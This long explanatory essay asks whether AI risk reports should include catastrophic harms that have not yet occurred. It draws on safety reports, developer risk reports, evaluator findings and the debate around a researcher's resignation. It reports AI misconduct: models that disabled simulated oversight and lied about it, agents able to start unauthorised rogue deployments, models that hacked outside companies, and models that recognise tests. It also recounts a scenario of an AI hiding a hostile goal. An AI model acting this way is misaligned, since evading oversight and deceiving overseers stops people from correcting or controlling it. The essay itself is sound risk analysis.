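# Speculation or present concern: how the evidence for future catastrophic AI harm is judged

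## What AI risk reports are, and what "does not exist yet" can mean

An AI risk report is a document that states what harm an AI system or class of systems may cause, how likely that harm is, and on what evidence. Panels of scientists write such reports for governments, AI companies write them about their own models, and outside evaluators write them about several companies at once. Some of the harms they cover are familiar, such as fraud and blackmail with AI-generated content. Others have never happened. Nobody has documented an AI system that caused mass deaths or permanently escaped human control. Critics object that catastrophic dangers from AI do not exist yet and so do not belong in a risk report. Defenders answer that a risk report should describe what may happen, and how likely it is, before it happens. The two sides disagree on some facts about AI, but they also use the phrase "does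 not exist yet" for at least five different claims, and separating those claims makes much of the dispute easier to follow.

### Three kinds of report

Governments initiated the *International AI Safety Report* at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026, with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report is written for policymakers but recommends no policy. It reviews research published before December 2025 and states what that research supports and where it is limited. Its claims concern general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task) as a class. On biological weapons, for example, it reports that one model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, but that nobody knows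 how much this raises the real danger, since an attacker would still need materials and equipment.

The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capability. It focuses on them because they present the most acute form of the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting for proof that may come too late.

Developers' reports make narrower claims. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, released in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) asked whether the deployed models of Anthropic, the company behind Claude, might act on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They put the risk at "very low, but not completely negligible". They called the document a "risk report" rather than a "safety case", which is an argument that a system is acceptably safe, because they wanted only to describe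 the level of risk as they saw it, not to claim that it had fallen below a limit fixed in advance.

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) widened the subject to all the company's activities, including models that it runs only internally. It rates three of its four threats "very low": sabotage by AI models, automated research, and the production of known types of chemical or biological weapon. It adds "but not negligible" for sabotage and for these weapons. It rates the fourth threat, novel chemical or biological weapons, "low", with substantial uncertainty. For each threat, the company aims to assess both the risk that its own systems add to what other developers' systems already pose and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. These can differ, since a company may add little to a large danger.

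Anthropic also concludes from these ratings that its continued development of AI passes a cost-benefit test for society. A company that writes such a report has a stake in the answer. Outsiders review parts of the report, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their text.

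In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Misalignment here means a model's tendency to act against the intentions of the people who build or use it. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the judgement into separate claims that critics can challenge individually, such as that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that unnoticed severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.

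*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a third-party report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It came out in May and covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a joint one for the public. It asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the agents of early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. METR was assessing what the agents could have done at the time, and did not claim that they had started any rogue deployments.

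### Harm, hazard and risk

Harm is damage that somebody has suffered, such as a death, an injury or a theft. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and a risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. For example, offering the public a model that can write working attack code is a hazard. A theft that a criminal commits with the code is a harm. The risk is the chance of such thefts over the next year, combined with the sums at stake. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, already uses part of this vocabulary in a public monitor that sorts AI news into incidents and hazards. Its entry for Anthropic's August report is titled *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026).

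By definition, a statement of risk concerns the probability and severity of a harm, so nobody can refute it by pointing out that the harm has not occurred. Taken literally, "the risk does not exist" means that the probability is zero or that the harm would not matter, which is a much stronger claim than that nothing has happened so far. A critic may mean something more modest, for instance that the harm lies in the future or that nobody has a sound way to estimate its probability.

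Catastrophic harm is harm on the scale of mass deaths or the breakdown of a society's basic functions. Existential risk is the extreme case, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The difference is whether humanity can recover. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count a catastrophe as non-existential if people survive, can preserve or rebuild enough of civilisation, and keep or can regain a real say in their future. They distinguish three outcomes that fail this test: extinction, irreversible collapse, and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over where civilisation goes but may still live in comfort.

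Not everyone separates catastrophic risk from existential risk. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms from AI, such as existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and declines to adopt any statute's definition. A "low" rating from Anthropic therefore covers a wider range of outcomes than extinction. The distinction also matters for evidence, because proof that AI can cause severe disruption is far from proof that it can cause disruption from which nobody recovers.

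### Five states of a danger

The evidence for a danger can be of five kinds: harm has occurred, a system has acted dangerously without causing serious harm, someone has demonstrated the capability in a test, researchers project the capability from a trend, or the danger is supported only by argument. There are examples of all five in AI-enabled cyberattacks, in which an AI system helps break into, steal from or sabotage computers.

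**Harm has occurred.** Bengio and colleagues find strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers use AI in their operations. In November 2025, one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people intervening only at critical decisions. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) adds cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to measure "uplift", meaning how much more harm an attacker did with AI than they would have done without it.

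That comparison is difficult. The volume of data stolen by ten major ransomware families rose by 92.7%, but Bengio and colleagues judge that AI's contribution to the growth in data theft was limited and probably secondary to other causes. They leave open whether AI has made attacks more frequent or more severe overall, partly because better detection would also raise the number of recorded attacks. It is therefore uncertain how much harm AI has added, although AI-assisted attacks have certainly caused harm.

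**A system has acted dangerously without grave harm.** In August 2026, Rep. Casar's office (2026) wrote to Anthropic with questions about three incidents in which its models had hacked outside companies without Anthropic's knowledge. According to a later letter from the office, the earliest took place in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, which NDTV summarised in *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*, mentions a model that gained administrator access, changed system settings and read an individual's private information. That person suffered a kind of harm, so this state differs from documented harm in degree.

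These incidents also show how quickly a danger's status can change. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, could still write that nobody had reported a real-world cyberattack that was autonomous from start to finish.

**Somebody has shown the capability in a test.** At the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found on its own 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, along with others nobody had planted. Such results carry over only partly to real attacks, because most evaluations test isolated skills and many give the model source code that a real attacker would not have. One system placed in the top 3% of a 2025 high-school-level contest but solved nothing in a professional one. Tests can also understate a danger. Bengio and colleagues note reports that outsiders built extra software around some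 models and got stronger cyber performance from them than testers had measured before release.

**Researchers project the capability from a trend.** At the start of 2026, one such capability was carrying out a long, multi-stage cyberattack reliably and without human help. Bengio and colleagues found that AI systems still lost track of their progress in long operations and failed to recover from simple errors. They also reported that the length of task AI agents can handle alone had doubled every seven months on average since 2019. At that pace, a system that can manage half an hour of skilled work will manage eight hours of it after four doublings, or 28 months. This projection assumes that the trend continues and that breaking into a guarded network resembles the tasks used to measure the trend. Bengio and colleagues consider a plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration all plausible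 between now and 2030.

**The danger rests on argument alone.** No incident, test or trend line directly shows a cyberattack ending civilisation for good. Sienicki and Sienicki list cyber instability as a possible pathway to civilisational catastrophe and argue that failures could spread together if essential institutions depend on the same models and infrastructure. The harm would then have to spread on a large scale, and efforts to stop it and recover from it would both have to fail. They say each step needs its own argument, and they decline to estimate a probability for the whole sequence. Known ransomware cases support the first step but provide little evidence about whether recovery would fail.

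### What the denial denies

Someone who says "the danger does not exist yet" may be denying any of these five, and whether they are right depends on how large a danger they have in mind. The table applies the statement to two sizes of cyberattack.

| What the speaker denies | Intrusion or theft with AI assistance | Attack that breaks down a society's basic functions |
|---|---|---|
| Harm has occurred | False | True: nobody has reported one |
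| A system has acted dangerously | False | True at that scale; the 2026 intrusions were far smaller |
| A test has shown the capability | False | True of the whole attack; tests have shown some of its parts |
| A trend points to the capability | False | Open: it depends on how far one extends the trend |
| There is an argument for the danger | False | False, though people dispute how good the argument is |

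Suppose an official says that the cyber danger from AI does not exist yet, and an engineer replies that it plainly does. If he means a month-long national blackout and she means a hospital having to pay a ransom, both are right, and they could clear up the confusion by talking longer. The disagreement is harder to resolve if they both mean the blackout and agree about every incident, test and trend. The official may still think that a risk report should include a danger only when there is documented harm, or at least a dangerous act in the real world, while the engineer may accept a test result and a rising trend. No further fact about AI would resolve this, because they disagree about what evidence is sufficient for a risk report.

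Bengio and colleagues cover both kinds of danger in one document. They write that some emerging risks are "already materialising, with documented harms", while others "remain more uncertain but could be severe if they materialise". They count harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities among the risks with robust empirical evidence. For risks that may come with future capabilities, the evidence consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis.

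Loss of control is the clearest case of an uncertain risk that Bengio and colleagues give. They define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They find that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" but are improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. In laboratory settings, models that researchers had told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. Some experts think catastrophic outcomes are implausible, while others think human extinction is plausible. Bengio and colleagues say the evidence cannot yet show whether or how today's behaviour would develop into a loss of control.

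METR found that AI agents have the means to start a small rogue deployment, running without permission, but cannot make it robust. People would still have good prospects of ending such a deployment, so it falls outside Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control. Critics can therefore cite both documents accurately when they say that loss of control does not exist yet, as can defenders who say that its early signs have appeared in tests and that METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

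## The case against reporting dangers that have not appeared

Most critics of warnings about catastrophic AI harm object to the probabilities people assign to such dangers, to laws based on those dangers, or to the attention the warnings draw away from harms such as fraud and surveillance. Few ask for the warnings to stop. A reader can accept one of these objections and reject the others, so it matters which one an argument supports.

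### Four separate objections

The broadest objection is that a danger nobody has observed does not belong in a risk report. Some dismissals come close to this. In September 2026, Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* called warnings of extinction "laughable on their face" when applied to the AI products now on sale. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, complains that such dangers divert attention to science fiction. Yet his own table of AI risks includes superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and lists its current impact as "None observed", which is one way to report a danger that has not appeared.

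A narrower objection is that a report may describe the danger but should not assign it a probability. Josh Marshall complains in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* that AI researchers assign events probabilities they have no framework to calculate.

Other critics object only to basing policy on such dangers or on estimates of their probability. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their main essays, includes one from July 2024 whose title calls extinction probabilities "too unreliable to inform policy". The two Princeton computer scientists object to governments relying on such figures, but do not ask forecasters to stop publishing them. Narayanan rejects the broadest objection. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, an interview from July 2026, he counts existential threats among the "valid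 things to worry about" and says he is glad that people research them.

The remaining objection is about priority. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) wants urgent legislation against fraud, child sexual abuse imagery, copyright violation and political deepfakes. Someone whose only objection is about priority could accept a chapter on extinction in a risk report, as long as present harms came first and got most of the effort.

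### Jacob Coxon's resignation

All four objections surfaced in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a little-known researcher, left Anthropic. Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model first learns from a large body of text. He announced his resignation on X on 8 September, in posts that International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes at length. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence that improves itself, and wrote that the people developing AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity by 2030.

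Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, and Stanciuc (2026) leads with this admission in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, said that the more senior people in the field tend to be more worried, according to the Czech news report *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI* (Computertrends, 2026). The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

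These are different kinds of claims. Coxon's most quoted sentence is about what AI developers believe, and anyone can check it by asking them. Hubinger's 10% is his personal estimate, not an Anthropic forecast. His remark about the missing plan describes the state of his own field. The press sometimes confused these claims. Mark O'Connell, a columnist for The Irish Times, for example, attributed the 10% to Coxon.

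Hubinger denied that existing models could wipe out humanity. Coxon told CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now", because current models could damage infrastructure but could not outsmart people on the necessary scale. Defector was therefore criticizing a claim that neither man made when it mocked the idea that autocorrect will exterminate humanity.

As evidence, Coxon cited a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. He called such events "warning shots". He also cited fast progress in hacking and research, and reported that colleagues at Anthropic spoke of the next year or two as "crunch time". In Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he added that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety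 to beat a competitor, but he feared what the pressure to win might lead to later. He had worked there for four months and left before he owned any of his shares, so he was less likely to be talking up the company's value, but he also had little time to observe how it behaves.

Ball found the evidence weak. He thought CNN should have asked Coxon whether the Hugging Face attack was his only evidence, since anyone who followed the news could have told the same story. He cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that engineers had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had mistakenly left the model a way to reach the internet. She said OpenAI's operators could have shut the model down at any time if they had been paying attention.

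Coxon and Mitchell agree about what happened. Her account is a good reason not to describe the attack as an AI system beyond human control. The attack is weak evidence about human extinction, which would require a model that could defeat people who were trying hard to stop it. But a danger that people can stop "if they pay attention" is still a danger when they don't, and the attack is decent evidence that a leading company can fail to watch its own systems.

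Some long-standing sceptics took Coxon more seriously than Ball did. Marshall quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI's abilities. Marcus thought Coxon exaggerated what AI would do soon, but called Coxon's testimony a "disconcerting (and plausible)" first-hand view of dangerous thinking inside two leading companies.

### Are the builders experts on the future?

News programmes gave weight to Coxon and Hubinger because they build AI, and several critics attacked that reasoning. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, describes a BBC *Newsnight* interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". According to Ball, the presenter was visibly stunned but did not ask how anybody could have arrived at the estimate. Ball also quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who laments "how expertise is being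 constructed in this news cycle". Both think the AI industry defines the question and also supplies the experts who answer it.

Their point also applies to optimists. Ball notes that drug developers despair when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind predicts that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. Marshall, crediting Marcus, says that most AI insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields they expect it to come from. Someone who expects an engineered pandemic, for instance, is making claims about virology and public health, and experience training language models does not help much with those.

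Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that anybody has the relevant expertise. She told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses, influenced by people's wishes. In her book *Prophecy* she argues that the wide spread of estimates shows how clueless everyone is. The newspaper compares two results from 2023. One group of nine forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. A larger group, including 89 people with strong forecasting records, gave a 0.38% chance of extinction through AI by 2100. The groups answered different questions about different periods, so disagreement does not explain the whole gap. Véliz thinks the lower estimates are probably closer to the truth, which suggests that she considers some guesses better than others.

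The argument from expertise is strong against Hubinger's 10% estimate but much weaker against other things that insiders report. Hubinger is about as well placed as anyone to know whether Anthropic has a method for aligning superintelligence, just as an engineer can know that a bridge has had no load test without being able to forecast its traffic. A risk report could include his admission that Anthropic has no such method and leave out his estimate. Anyone who rejects both because he works in the industry is judging his motives rather than his expertise.

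### What anyone could check beforehand

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that predictions of AI catastrophe are unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could show them to be wrong. If so, they are not scientific claims and have little place in a document that presents evidence. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) add that no single text unites the people who worry about AI, so critics have no standard argument to answer and, after refuting one version, soon meet another.

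Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, give a way to examine the charge. They used language models to break speakers' arguments in 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast into premises, including unstated ones. Each premise is a fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. Andreessen was one of five guests in their pilot study, but the sceptical argument they lay out in full comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI.

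LeCun concludes that sudden, uncontrollable superintelligence is implausible. His stated premises include the following:

- Human-level AI will arrive gradually, because it needs advances in memory, reasoning, planning and the modelling of the world.
- Intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and designers can control how AI behaves.
- Society will improve its safeguards as AI improves, much as engineers made jet engines safe over decades.

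Truong and colleagues supply the premises that he leaves unsaid, such as that AI safety will develop like the safety of other complex technologies, and that gradual progress will leave enough time for it. (They attach confidence scores to the premises, but these measure how surely the speaker relied on a premise, and say nothing about whether it is true.)

LeCun's case does not support the charge that doom is unfalsifiable. He thinks the catastrophe story makes false assumptions about the world, and an assumption can be found false only if it is testable, at least in principle. Some of his own premises are forecasts that nobody can confirm today either. Across the podcast, Truong and colleagues found that disagreement about extinction came mostly from different beliefs about whether advanced AI will develop properties its designers cannot anticipate, and they found little disagreement about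 values.

The argument for catastrophe can be split up in the same way. Some of its steps are open to checking now.

| Step in the argument | Can people check it before a catastrophe? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI comes to outperform experts at hacking, research and planning | Yes, through tests and trends | Years of stagnation below expert level |
| AI speeds up its own improvement | Yes, by measuring how much research it does without people | Projects keep failing without human direction |
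| AI systems act against instructions | Yes, for existing models | Such acts become rarer as models become more capable |
| A superior system hides a hostile goal until nobody can stop it | In part, by testing whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour | Good behaviour alone would not |
| Humanity cannot stop the system or recover | No, except for small parts of the problem | Success in drills, though only weakly |

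Andreessen's charge is strongest against the claim that an AI system could hide its goal. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has an ending in which a superintelligent system waits until the problem of alignment appears solved, brings prosperity, and kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. Before the disaster, people would see the same long run of good behaviour that they would see from a safe system. Defenders have to say what else would distinguish the two, such as an inspection of the system's internal workings. Otherwise, no good news could count as evidence against the story.

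Dates make a forecast easier to test. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, points out that the forecasters named 2027 as the single most likely year, although their median estimates fell somewhat later. If nothing like superhuman AI exists by the early 2030s, their forecast will have failed, but the broader claim that AI might one day kill everyone will not have been disproved. Hubinger's estimate is harder to refute. If the true chance of extinction within the decade is 10%, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, while a critic who puts the danger near zero expects survival with a probability of almost 100%. Ten years without extinction would therefore hardly favour either view.

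Sceptics also make claims that events can refute. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argued that language models do not pursue goals and have "no ability to act in the world", and that the software that turns them into agents relies on traditional parts that people can interpret. The agents that broke into Hugging Face make the claims about goals and action hard to maintain. Anyone who counts the absence of harm against alarming forecasts must also count such incidents against reassuring ones.

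### Ranking observed harms above speculative ones

El Louadi, by contrast, treats catastrophe as a testable claim and argues that sixty years without supporting evidence count against it. He starts from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a machine able to improve its own design would set off an "intelligence explosion". His manuscript, which was under review when he posted it in November 2025, sorts AI risks by how good the evidence is, how soon they might arrive, and how well people can deal with them.

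El Louadi wants governments to deal at once with "Level 1" risks, which are observable: lost jobs, biased output, and the concentration of power in a few companies. "Level 2" risks are speculative: a superintelligence with the wrong goals, and AI that keeps improving itself without human help. He argues that attention to Level 2 wastes resources, because nobody can design the rules until the threatening system exists. He also argues that it lets the biggest companies pose as the only competent guardians of safety, and leads the public to put up with present harms to avoid a worse one.

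To support the ranking, he argues that AI progress has been smooth and has depended on people throughout. Humans devised every major advance in model design between 2023 and 2025. Annual spending on research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion over the period he charts, while yearly gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The exam figures support his argument less than he thinks, because scores cannot exceed 100% and gains must shrink as models approach full marks, however quickly they are improving at harder work. His claim that progress has depended on people has better support. Narayanan and Kapoor's list includes an essay from August 2026 whose title states that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research, although it calls its two case studies early evidence.

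El Louadi says that the absence of an intelligence explosion calls for a "Bayesian update", a revision of one's beliefs in proportion to the evidence, towards scepticism about catastrophe in the near term. The size of that revision depends on how likely the signs were to have appeared by now if the danger were real. People who expected the systems of 2025 to improve themselves should have lost confidence when that did not happen, but those who expect self-improvement only from much more capable systems predicted no explosion yet, as El Louadi did, so they have learned little from its absence.

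His two levels are also less distinct than their names suggest. For lost jobs, he cites more than 300 million jobs "at risk", which is a projection. He places every alignment failure seen so far in Level 1, as an ordinary engineering problem that can probably be solved. Level 2 contains only superintelligence and runaway self-improvement, so "None observed" is true of it almost by definition. A report of a model deceiving its testers would therefore count as evidence of a Level 1 problem, and only superintelligence could change the entry in Level 2.

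The ranking also omits severity. A government can use it to see which harms have the best evidence and which it can act on. But risk combines probability with severity, so a ranking by evidence alone cannot show which risk is greater.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's case does not depend on dangerous AI being impossible. *AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects treating it as a separate species. They do not use "normal" to mean unimportant, and their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), stresses that a normal technology need not be mundane or predictable.

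In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the slower stages that follow, in which products are built and spread through society. A language model is an invention, a code editor that uses it is a product, and it spreads as people and firms learn to work differently. Companies have to reorganise their work and satisfy regulators, so an impressive test score changes little at first. Narayanan expects the largest effects to take decades. If he is right, institutions will have time to notice problems and respond, as they did with earlier technologies.

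Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted much of this for jobs but not for safety. He argued that AI produces dangerous abilities that even its developers do not foresee, which could justify stopping companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that their argument about slow adoption concerns employment. Slow adoption does not protect anyone from misuse, they wrote, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

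On misuse, they rely on the balance between attack and defence. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws faster than any person could. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because of their deeper access to their own systems. The history was rough, they admit, with a period when teenagers could bring down major websites, and they do not expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default. They want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification and would not hold for long, since models that anyone can download are only months behind the best.

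None of this counts against reporting dangers early. Several measures Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would make little sense without it. To prepare for attacks that have not happened, they want companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders more carefully, and trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help so that defenders can find gaps in their defenses. They also think testing models before release could give defenders more time, if done well. When the public is only months behind the leading companies, defenders benefit from knowing in advance which ability is about to spread.

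Their clarification about attackers may also apply beyond misuse. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need a firm to reorganise its work around them. If an AI system can cause serious harm by acting without permission, slow adoption offers little protection, and the argument must depend on whether people can detect and stop the system.

### Critics who moved during 2026

The psychologist Steven Pinker changed his position in part. In 2019 he argued that frightening AI scenarios depend on powerful technology being built without obvious safeguards. Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019) includes his example of a machine that turns people into paperclips because it has no other goal. He wrote that nobody would build such a machine, since even his food processor has a safety guard.

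By September 2026, Pinker had admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*, a Chinese report on his open letter to the blogger Scott Alexander. He now takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and recommends careful safety engineering under independent oversight. His earlier reassurance depended on developers taking obvious precautions, so his admission about recklessness weakens it considerably.

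Pinker did not moderate his view on extinction. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that Pinker had doubted further progress at each generation of models since 2019 and had been wrong each time. In November, Pinker published an essay that distinguishes AI safety, which he supports, from AI doom, which he still rejects.

Ball's objection broadened within a month. In mid-September he complained that Hubinger's number seemed to have no basis, and by October he held that the real dispute was about letting the industry frame the subject, not about numbers. A better-founded estimate might have answered his first complaint, but it could not answer the second.

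A decade ago, O'Connell spent months among people who were already predicting an AI catastrophe, and he says he believes them no more now than he did then. In the same column, he counts recent attempts to make biological weapons with Claude among the "real threats", although those attempts had not caused a catastrophe.

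## The case for reporting dangers before they appear

Defenders of early warnings begin with the meaning of "risk". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists several technical senses of the word, including the usual combination of probability and severity, and an unwanted event that "may or may not occur". None of them requires the event to have happened already. After a thief empties a bank account, the theft is a loss, and the remaining risk is that he or someone else will do it again.

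A report confined to harms that have already happened is an incident record. Such records are useful, but using one to predict next year's harms requires assuming that the future will resemble the past, which is also a forecast. Critics who want governments to deal with AI-enabled fraud first hold that view partly because they expect the fraud to continue. Both sides make forecasts, and they disagree about how far a forecast may go beyond what people have already observed.

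If risk reports could include only documented harm, they could never cover the gravest danger, human extinction, because nobody would be left to document it.

Harm can also occur without appearing in the record. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) imagines a chemical that raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0% to 10.5% among 1,000 people. The chemical gives about five of them cancer, but researchers could not tell so small a rise from chance.

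The definition alone does not answer sceptics, so defenders also need evidence about AI. The encyclopedia entry uses a grass snake to distinguish risk from uncertainty. A walker who does not know whether the snake is poisonous is uncertain, but she runs no risk of poisoning, because grass snakes are not poisonous. A sceptic can likewise argue that people do not know how AI will develop and mistake their ignorance for a danger of extinction.

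### Official registers of things that have not happened

Governments already report some dangers in advance. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country, includes a failure of the whole electricity transmission system. Great Britain has never had a nationwide loss of power, according to the Cabinet Office's *Failure of the National Electricity Transmission System (NETS)*. In *National Grid*, a written answer to Parliament, the energy minister Michael Shanks (2025) said the system had gone 75 years without one. The government still lists the event as unlikely but catastrophic, because water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications would quickly fail too.

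Another entry is "disease X", a pandemic caused by a pathogen nobody has identified yet. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) puts its likelihood over the next five years at 5–25% and assumes that up to half the population would fall ill. Assessing even familiar dangers involves projection. Floods happen every year, but the guide warns that the number of English properties at risk could rise from 6.3 million to 8 million by 2050.

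Officials describe each danger through a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version once they have excluded highly unlikely extremes. UKHSA, the UK's health security agency, says its own scenarios of this type are not predictions of what is most likely to happen. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) gives each score a confidence rating that reflects the quality of the evidence and the assumptions behind the score. The highest likelihood score starts at only 25%, because every event on the register is fairly unlikely. A reader of the blackout entry learns how bad a blackout would be and how likely officials think it is, but has no reason to expect one.

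Critics can fairly reply that engineers understand blackouts much better than they understand superintelligence. Spain and Portugal had major power outages in 2025, whereas no country has permanently lost control of an AI system. The UK government also treats the two dangers differently. When asked in February 2026 whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, said that the science department's own register of AI risks includes them, but he did not promise that the national register would. The guide to that edition, published in July, classes AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge like climate change that can make sudden emergencies worse. The registers are a good precedent for reporting events that have never happened, but they do not show that an AI catastrophe deserves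 an entry next to the blackout.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues attribute the evidence dilemma to AI changing faster than researchers can study its effects. Measures that policymakers adopt too early may fail or do harm, and can become entrenched, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprepared for a serious danger.

Scientists place the burden of proof on whoever claims that something exists. This keeps false claims out of textbooks but also excludes some true ones. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson contrasts this with a decision about an aircraft engine that may have a serious defect. Delaying the flight when the engine is sound is a much smaller mistake than taking off when it is faulty. He concludes that a decision-maker would not be rational to ignore every indication of danger that falls short of full scientific proof. A finding can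 be too weak for a textbook but strong enough for a risk report, as long as the report describes how weak the evidence is.

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, writes in his foreword that the second edition includes scenarios and forecasts to give policymakers a more specific picture of the range of possible outcomes, despite the uncertainty. The philosophical article *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* describes situations in which people lack probabilities and may not even know the possible outcomes. Scenarios help because an outcome has to be described before anyone can estimate its probability.

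The OECD wrote four scenarios for AI in 2030, and Bengio and colleagues consider all of them plausible:

- **Progress stalls.** AI systems quickly do tasks that take people hours, but they remain unreliable. The historical parallel is the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at 500 knots.
- **Progress slows.** AI systems are useful assistants that still cannot robustly learn new skills. The discovery of antibiotics slowed in this way after the 1960s.
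- **Progress continues.** AI systems complete many professional computer tasks that might take a person a month, with people setting the overall direction.
- **Progress accelerates.** AI systems match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and can revise their own strategic goals.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, supplied probabilities for some of the steps along the way. In one pilot study, it asked how likely AI was to make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%. Superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting skills, gave 8%, and their figure rose to 18% on the assumption that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. An official can use the scenarios and these figures to see which developments to prepare for and which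 ones should change her mind, but neither gives the probability of a catastrophe.

Bengio and colleagues warn policymakers against both underestimating abilities that emerge quickly and overreacting to technical advances that never become practical. They consider it essential to plan for several scenarios at once. The UK Government Office for Science does this in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which updates scenarios it first developed in 2023.

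### Bengio's replies to those who dismiss the danger

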